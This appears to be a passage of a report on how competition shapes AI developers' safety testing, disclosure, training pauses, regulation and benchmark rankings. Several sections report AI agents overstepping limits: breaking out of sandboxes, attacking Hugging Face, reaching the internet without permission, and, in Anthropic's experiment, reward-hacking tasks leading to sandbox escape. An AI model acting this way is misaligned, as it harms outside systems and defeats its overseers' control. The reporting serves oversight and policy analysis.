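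Whether a pause would help depends largely on how adversaries would get the result. If Chinese researchers would soon find the weaknesses themselves, a pause delays defenders and gains little. It is safer to hold off on the research until the old systems are gone if adversaries would have to steal it. Goldwasser also credits open inquiry and independent peer review for much of cryptography's strength, and the withheld findings have had no public review. CIRG asks developers to share which systems they tried to attack, which ones resisted and how much effort they put into each. Much of that would reassure users without helping an attacker.

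### When giving a model away is good business

Companies that release open weights also have commercial reasons for doing so. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival, or as little behind, as possible. A developer that opens its model gains benefits such as outside improvements, reputation and recruits, but its rivals also gain because they can study the model and build on it. Opening is worthwhile if the developer gains more than its best rival does.

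Suppose the leader's capability is 10 and a follower's is 6, and either would gain 1 by opening its model. If the follower opened its model, the leader would gain 0.2 by learning from it, and the gap would narrow from 4 to 3.2. If the leader opened its model, the follower would gain 3, and the gap would narrow from 4 to 2. So only the follower opens its model, although the leader's release would add more to total progress.

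A third company can make partial openness the follower's best choice. If the third company is at 9 and would gain 3 from the follower's full release, it would reach 12 and overtake the leader. That would hurt the follower more than the release would help it. The follower does best by opening about 36% of its work, where the third company draws level with the leader. This may be one reason developers publish model weights but keep their training data private.

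Developers' own reasons fit the model fairly well. After Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, one of its engineers wrote that a closed model would have attracted far less attention, and that outside developers had quickly improved K2. Mistral, a French company that released the weights of its Large 4 in October 2026, appeals to businesses and governments that want to run a model on their own servers. According to The Rundown AI, Amazon presented Ergo, released on December 1, as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon gives Ergo away but can still earn money by renting customers the computers to run it.

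Mladenovic and colleagues' model leaves out misuse, yet predicts that leading developers will keep their AI models closed while followers open theirs. Concern for safety would lead to the same pattern, because the strongest models are the most dangerous to give away. Safety and commercial advantage are just as hard to separate in politics. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who fears that researchers could lose access to Chinese models, which they can modify and study more freely than closed ones. Restricting those models would also remove some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

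Releasing a model's weights openly is a safety risk because nobody can recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common standard for deciding which models are safe to release openly, so one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing it in October 2026. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. The model whose weights Moonshot published on November 4 is still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot gave up some performance for safety, but too little to show that it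 would also accept lower sales.

### Telling the motives apart

Four questions can help to separate the motives: whether withholding costs the company money, whether defenders get access, whether an outsider confirms the danger, and whether the restriction ends when a rival catches up. The last question reveals little if the rival releases an equally dangerous model to everyone, because further secrecy then protects nobody and a company with either motive would be expected to end its restriction. It reveals more if the rival restricts its model too. A company worried about safety should then keep its own restriction, while one that wants sales has a reason to release its model widely before the rival does.

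It is hard to tell how much Anthropic lost in sales by restricting access to Mythos Preview. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter when the restriction began. Revenue might have grown faster with a wider release, or Anthropic might have lacked the computing power to offer one. The technology and cybersecurity companies it chose were defenders, but they were also attractive customers. Giving access to defenders who can't pay, or who compete with Anthropic, would be better evidence of concern for safety.

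The danger was real. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face to unreleased AI models, so the industry's strongest models can break into real companies. The role of competition is unclear. OpenAI was preparing its own restricted model, and Anthropic announced a version for wider release two months after the preview. Anthropic had promised to wait for safeguards, and only someone who had tested them could tell whether the safeguards or the competition determined the date.

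The evidence for a safety motive is clearer with the cryptographic findings. Hardly anyone could legally buy an attack on the internet's encryption, so withholding the findings loses little revenue, and the question about money doesn't help much. But both companies are paying to replace their own systems years early, which suggests that they believe the danger is real. Defenders can protect themselves by moving to the new standards without knowing the method. US agencies have confirmed that the findings affect systems in use. The NSA isn't a neutral judge, because a secret weakness could help it read foreign messages, but it has urged a faster move to the new standards, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to keep using the old flaws.

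Each company also knows that the other found weaknesses, so secrecy gives neither much of an advantage over its closest rival, though it may give both an advantage over companies that haven't found the weaknesses. A company may also be withholding something because officials asked it to. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly.

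EFF's old complaint about GPT-2 suggests also checking whether a developer has said when it will publish, since responsible disclosure is supposed to end in publication. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date. They will have less reason for secrecy once most systems use the new standards, but some reason may remain for years because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them whenever they learn how.

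## Do developers test less when rivals are close?

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Two years later, some testers had less than a week to check its newest model. Competition had grown much fiercer, but releases had also become more frequent and models harder to test, so a shorter schedule alone doesn't show that rivals were the cause. Better evidence comes from the timing of releases, safety rules that mention competitors, and times when developers stopped training.

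### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers less time to evaluate its models, based on interviews with eight people who worked for the company or tested its models from outside. Testers had "just days" for evaluations that they said would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They had six months to test GPT-4, and discovered some worrying capabilities only after two months. One person testing o3 said OpenAI had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

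Both summaries of the report blame competition for OpenAI's cuts to safety testing. TechBriefly mentions DeepSeek and other makers of open-weight models, while City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* lists Google, Meta and xAI. With so many rivals named, it is hard to say which one OpenAI was hurrying to beat.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of the conference, and that safety staff had nine days to assess the model and no time to double-check their work. If that is right, OpenAI set its deadline around a competitor's event. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

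OpenAI responded to the 2025 report by saying it had automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation could explain much of the shorter testing time, because a program can run overnight what once took a team a week. It doesn't resolve another complaint, that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the versions were practically identical, but outsiders couldn't check this.

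GPT-4 also sets a high baseline for the comparison. OpenAI used part of the six months to train the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and it had no close rival at the time. By 2025 it was releasing a notable model every few months. If it had spent six months on each, it would have been testing several at once and selling models half a year behind its best. That would be a serious disadvantage when leads last only months, so the frequent releases are partly a result of competition.

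### Why outside testers can't keep up

Time was still short in July 2026, when some outside testers said they were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes several other problems, and a later release date would solve only some of them.

Testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. If a test needs 20,000 runs and the cap is 2,000 a day, a tester with five days can finish only half of it. More days or a higher cap would help, but the developer would have to give testers computing power that it could sell or use for research. The cost of computing is therefore hard to separate from commercial pressure, even when no rival is about to release anything.

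Other difficulties have little to do with the schedule. Models score so highly on many cybersecurity benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder test built on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and an extra month of testing gives them more opportunities to do so.

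The companies' experience is mixed on whether longer testing finds more problems. Testers found worrying capabilities in GPT-4 after two months that they would have missed in a week. But after Claude models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Running the old tests for longer might have found nothing, and Anthropic has since added tests aimed at that behaviour.

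Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release comes too late because a capable model can do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, the number of days of testing before a launch is becoming a poor measure of care, and researchers would have to look for the pressure to hurry earlier in development.

### Late and missing system cards

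A developer can also save time by releasing a model before writing up the tests. Within four months in 2025, three large developers each released a model without a system card.

| Model | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | A short one in mid-April, about three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None, though OpenAI put some test results online in May |
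| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, six weeks later |

Google told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But Google opened the experimental version to all users of its free app within days. Critics pointed out that Google had promised governments in 2023 and 2024 to report on the safety of its important models. A company in a hurry could label almost any model experimental to delay publishing its model card.

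OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model and so didn't need one. Lack of time doesn't explain the omission, since OpenAI was deciding which models need a card. GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3, which OpenAI released with a card two days later, so the omission probably hid little about the most serious dangers. But it left OpenAI to judge which of its own models need a card.

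xAI received the harshest criticism, some of it from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who had an obvious interest in the comparison. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. A missing card is therefore weak evidence of missing tests. But readers had to take his word for it for six weeks, during which anyone could use the model.

Late system cards also deprive rivals of safety lessons. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who read competitors' system cards to learn how they handle alignment training or monitoring. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that legal and social obstacles make it very hard for competitors to share such details privately. The published cards are their main source, and she thinks most would be more useful if they included more detail.

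Two more recent OpenAI models don't fit this pattern of delayed safety reports. OpenAI published a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and in September it promised to publish a card for Astra at launch. California has required such reports at release since January 2026. If a legal duty is enough to make a company publish on time, the earlier delays probably had more to do with priorities than with impossible schedules.

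### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have written competition into their safety rules. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks, and eight of them had set conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capabilities, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development.

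The version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, days after the Financial Times report, makes an exception for when another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

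OpenAI's defence is that strict safeguards achieve little once the danger is available elsewhere, because a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses can use the careless company's model instead. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, but it fails for harm that a model does without a criminal's help. When an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks a company, the damage is no smaller because a rival's agents might have done the same. The promise to stay more protective than the careless rival limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the others could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

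Anthropic had a similar exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy from October 2024. In February 2026 it went further and removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Time, the new policy still calls for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

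Under that remaining condition, the policy requires less as the race gets closer, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Chris Painter of METR warned in the same article that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

A lone pause might not make the world less safe. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely. But that calculation assumes three equally careful developers. Anthropic considers itself more careful than its rivals and thinks it needs to stay near the front to influence them, which outsiders can't easily test.

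These clauses are stronger evidence about cause than the testing times are, because OpenAI and Anthropic state in writing that rivals influence their safeguards. A short schedule would only let readers infer that influence. The clauses don't show how often competition changes an actual decision.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had entered real computer systems after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. In response, both companies interrupted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

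| Start | Company | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning | About a month |
| Late July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
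| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Open-ended when announced |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Developers rarely publish figures for the resources a precaution takes. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28, more than five weeks after the company discovered the attack.

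OpenAI's framework required the August slowdown of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Experts quoted in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought the models behind the July attack might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause. Anthropic paused five months after dropping its pledge to halt, so written commitments don't seem to have determined which company stopped.

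The summer pauses are only modest evidence that developers will put safety before competition. They overlapped, so neither company fell far behind its closest rival. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares while the public and officials watched. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the companies as competing to look the most attuned to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a better model. Competition may have both encouraged the pauses and kept them short.

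OpenAI's September pause is better evidence. On September 20, an agent without permission to use the internet found that it could reach a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses. An OpenAI manager quoted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) said the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had strengthened its systems. By then, Anthropic had restarted most of its reinforcement learning. President Trump had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), so OpenAI had no reason to expect a rule that would hold its rivals back too. OpenAI first wrote about resuming frontier training on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

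A developer with a close rival can still stop for several weeks once its models have visibly done harm. Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is the most informative source on whether competition makes developers careless beforehand. According to that account, by the spring of 2026 staff were producing training tasks faster than Anthropic's systems could check them. When Anthropic froze changes in April, it found faults in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Some rewarded cheating and others were impossible to complete. Reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings from automated monitors.

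Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the later incidents. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks on which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better.

This is good evidence that haste can weaken checks and that weaker checks can make models more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say that rivals caused the haste, and it might have wanted more training tasks even without rivals. Its decision to stop was also voluntary and came three months before the incidents. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Its revenue still more than doubled that quarter, so a pause can cost less than executives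 fear, at least when demand is growing that fast.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Cotra doubts that anyone could verify much yet, because the companies' claims about safety are too general to confirm or disprove. She would rather they published more of the evidence behind those claims.

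### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53 made some of these voluntary practices legal requirements on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. If they substantially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

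The law lets each company write its own promises and then holds the company to them, so vague promises are safer for the company. The first public dispute was about unclear wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

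SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. OpenAI earned that much about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of this size wouldn't persuade a company to delay an important release, although the publicity might.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines, of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's third-quarter revenue pace, 3% would be about $1.2 billion. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Most of the information it requires goes to officials rather than the public. Companies that follow the accompanying code of practice send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model around the time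 of release, and publish a summary where needed. The European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2, 2026, so enforcement has barely begun.

#### Models that never leave the company

Both laws were written mainly for released models, while the incidents of 2026 involved models in testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that developers sometimes run them with safeguards switched off. Switching them off can be necessary to measure what a model can do, but a system card for the released version may then describe a much safer system than the one employees were using.

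SB 53 partly covers internal models. Large developers must address the risks of internal use in their frameworks and regularly send summaries of their assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public doesn't see those summaries. Developers generally have to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's models could therefore hack Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure rule, as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

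In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier, to models still in training. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that tougher rules could protect OpenAI's head start by hindering competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, and the rule could be sensible whichever was stronger.

The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. But developers must notify the Commission when a model passes a computing threshold, and the Commission expects them to manage serious risks throughout development. Most of these duties probably don't apply to a model that a company never intends to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

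California has so far relied on a lawsuit to scrutinize OpenAI's internal testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in November 2026, calling it a public nuisance and accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions no charge under SB 53. The state blames the July attack on a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

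These are allegations, and a prosecutor has reason to present an accident as a choice. But the case could force OpenAI to hand over internal messages about why it tested dangerous models with so little supervision. If managers wrote that they couldn't wait because of Anthropic or Google, that would be stronger evidence that competition was the cause than any count of testing days.

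## How does competition for rankings distort benchmark scores?

Developers test their models for danger before release, but they also test them to show customers how capable they are. Much of the evidence of capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and from leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark scores or users' votes. A developer can rise in a ranking by building a better model. It can also rise without publishing false numbers if it enters many versions and keeps the best score, trains on questions like those in the test, sees the questions in advance, or reports only the benchmarks on which it did well.

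### Choosing the best of many attempts

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model on a leaderboard, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company publishes only the highest score, its model will on average look about 20 points better than it is. A rival that enters a single, equally good model gets no such advantage on average.

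The bonus is about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty, so most of it comes from the first ten. Collecting more votes shrinks the bonus, because quadrupling the votes halves the random error.

In practice the versions also differ in quality. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points too, the best of 27 scores will be about 28 points above the average version. About half of that gap reflects a real difference in quality. Testing versions to find a better model is sensible, but the published score still overstates that model's quality by about 14 points.

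### Meta's 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. On Arena's scale, a model with a 20-point lead over another should beat it about 53% of the time. The formula relies on a model's recorded contests being a fair sample, which they aren't if its developer can discard the entries that did badly.

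In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find models that never reached the public ranking, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in March, just before it released Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to university laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images.

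Arena did not dispute the count in its reply. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the old policy hadn't made this clear. This rule favours companies that know about it and have dozens of variants to enter.

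The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide because the paper's text reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while its summary reports about 100 from 10. Arena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, also argues that the simulation mixes up luck with the choice of a better model. In Arena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

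Arena's figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the random error has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical entries should score about 14 points too high. A standard deviation of 10 points, as in the example with 27 versions, corresponds to about 1,200 votes, and Arena may stop at 1,000.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores weren't meaningfully different. But this supports the complaint, because a developer that could publish the higher score would have moved ahead of four other models by chance. Two different versions of a larger Cohere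 model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and part of that gap probably reflects a real difference between them.

Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on the big developers for the models that draw visitors. Neither side was neutral, but some of their figures can be reconciled. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received only 8.9% of the site's data. Arena answered that the figure for open models was 40.9% and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper counts those separately, at 29.7%, which brings its total for open models to 38.6%.

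They still disagree about whether the data was distributed fairly. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. On some days a single model from one of these two companies took part in 34% of all contests, while no model from the small company Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it also gives the leading companies more of the questions people ask there.

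Arena has since changed some of its rules. The table compares Singh and colleagues' recommendations with Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Only the developer sees the results of a private test, and it can withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
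| List every model removed from the contests | Adopted |
| Favour models whose scores are still uncertain when choosing which to show | Not adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for users' experience |

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. The new votes reduce the part of the score that came from luck. If there are as many new votes as old ones and Arena averages the two, a 20-point bonus from luck falls to 10, and it disappears if Arena counts only the new votes. The developer still benefits from having chosen a better variant and received a larger share of users' questions.

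### Training towards the test

Before releasing Llama 4, Meta also entered a model that differed from the one it gave the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was a customised version, optimised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests and added the downloadable version to the site. A developer that wants a score before general release must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers choose a system prompt, or standing instructions, for a public entry. The October version no longer mentions this option.

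A developer can tune a model to voters' tastes without breaking any of these rules, especially if it has seen many of their questions. Voters repeat their own questions and each other's. Of the questions that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, using an OpenAI model as the judge.

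| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Arena objected that 500 fixed questions judged by a machine are not the same as its live contests. Singh and colleagues chose this test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained to do well on this kind of question, so the size of the gain on the live site is unknown.

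Some of the improvement may also be real, since a model that gives better answers to the questions in the Arena data is more useful to the people who ask them. The flat exam score doesn't rule this out, because a short round of training on conversations would rarely teach a model new facts. But a business choosing a model to read contracts learns little from a gain on the puzzles and coding questions that Arena's visitors enjoy. Arena also limits questions to 12,000 characters, so a long contract wouldn't fit.

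### Leaving out the bad scores

Two equally good models might each lead on ten of 20 benchmarks. If each developer publishes only the ten its model won, both can show a table in which their model wins every comparison. More precise measurement would not help, since every number in both tables is already correct.

A company may also have an innocent reason for leaving out a benchmark. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how AI companies stopped reporting scores on MMLU, which had been a standard comparison for years. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't been trained on the test answers can't score much above 93%, and the remaining differences between models mean little. An omission is more suspicious when models still differ widely on a benchmark and a company stops reporting it just as its own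 model falls behind.

Outsiders can test for selective reporting by choosing a list of benchmarks before a model comes out, running all of them, and comparing the scores the developer reported with those it left out. Consistently worse scores among those left out would suggest selective reporting. The test requires access to the model, so it cannot recover the scores of Meta's private variants, because Meta never released those versions.

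A developer can also get a more favourable comparison by limiting it to certain kinds of task. Models from Google and Meta, for example, have tended to do relatively well on Arena in creative writing and long conversations and relatively poorly in coding and mathematics. A company that advertises only its best category is accurate about that category, but a customer may assume the result applies to the whole model.

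### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days to solve. OpenAI paid for most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the questions and solutions for 250 of them and was to receive only the questions for the other 50.

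Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of o3 that December. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but didn't explain who owned the problems or could see the answers until its later clarification. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know that OpenAI was involved. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch AI can't blame OpenAI for that omission.

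OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and said that it had not used them to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check either statement. Access could help a developer even if it kept the problems out of its training data. Its researchers could try several training methods, use the answers to score the resulting models on FrontierMath, and keep the method that produced the highest score.

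The 50 reserved problems allow a partial check, although Epoch AI was still finalising them when it published its clarification. If a model does much better on the other 250, its developer has probably gained from having the solutions. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a small advantage, because a model that can solve 30% of such problems without having seen the solutions will often score anywhere from 17% to 43% on a set that size by chance.

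Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part. It now discloses on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. Disclosure has therefore improved more than other developers' access to the problems. Outside safety evaluators can face a similar conflict when they need a developer's permission to publish.

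The benchmark also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI addressed in a June 2026 update. Earlier scores were therefore less exact than they looked, regardless of who had seen the answers. A famous unsolved problem has no answer key to leak, which makes it attractive to companies as a demonstration.

### How an evaluator's weights steer investment

Even an honest leaderboard would influence what developers build, because its operator decides how much each skill counts. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models this as a contest in which the evaluator sets the weight of each skill. Each developer then divides its investment among the skills to maximize its wins against rivals, minus the cost of that investment.

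Suppose two identical developers compete on coding and writing, with diminishing returns to investment in each. (Investing x in a skill yields a capability of log(1 + x), each unit of investment costs 1/18, and winning every comparison is worth 1.) If both skills have a weight of one half, each developer invests 1.25 units in each skill. If the evaluator raises the weight of coding to two thirds, each developer invests 2 units in coding and only 0.5 in writing.

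Neither developer gains an advantage from the change, since each still wins half the comparisons, as it would if both invested nothing. But the spending does give users better models, and the weights determine which skills improve. In this example, a skill with a weight of zero would receive no investment, however much it mattered to the public.

Identical developers end up with identical models, but developers that differ may specialise. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, one developer is four times as productive in the first skill and the other is four times as productive in the second. Each invests only in its own strength, even though the evaluator weights the two skills equally.

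They compared the theory with Arena's rankings from March 2024 to September 2026, which covered 422 models from 59 organisations. Developers improved more in categories where they had been further behind. For every 10 points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next releases gained about 4.8 points more. The top of the ranking also became more crowded between July 2024 and September 2026, as the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53% and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%.

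The models haven't become interchangeable. Some developers kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses in every quarter, such as Cohere's strength in creative writing. Customers also spread their use across more developers. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure weights developers by their share of use, so even many tiny ones barely affect it.

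Raman and colleagues warn that none of this establishes that leaderboards caused the convergence, because competition and model development change together. Developers also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and sell to customers who all want better coding. Some of the narrowing could come from the distortions Singh and colleagues describe, because both studies rely on Arena's data. Companies that learn to please Arena's voters will get closer in its scores.

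Those distortions matter more now that models' scores are closer together. An extra 10 or 20 points often left the order unchanged when the gaps were larger, but it can now decide which developer gets to announce first place.

### Do researchers believe the rankings?

Developers would gain little by gaming leaderboards if everyone ignored them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, about how they choose models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and seven knew that companies can tune models to fixed benchmarks. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes, and some said they used rankings to narrow their options before trying models themselves.

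Researchers who distrust rankings still have to take them into account, at least in language research. All three participants from that field said reviewers expect them to compare their methods with the top models. One of the eight participants had been asked why they hadn't used a larger model, which their university couldn't afford to run. Participants from other fields reported no such pressure.

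Sadeghi and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but kept using them. Five had barely heard of leaderboards before the study, and the paper's own count of themes records this attitude in only six. The study recruited participants through one Canadian university and personal contacts, so it also doesn't show how companies, which provide most of developers' revenue, choose models. Seven of the eight participants wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs, which businesses would presumably want too.

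### Perplexity as a speed limit

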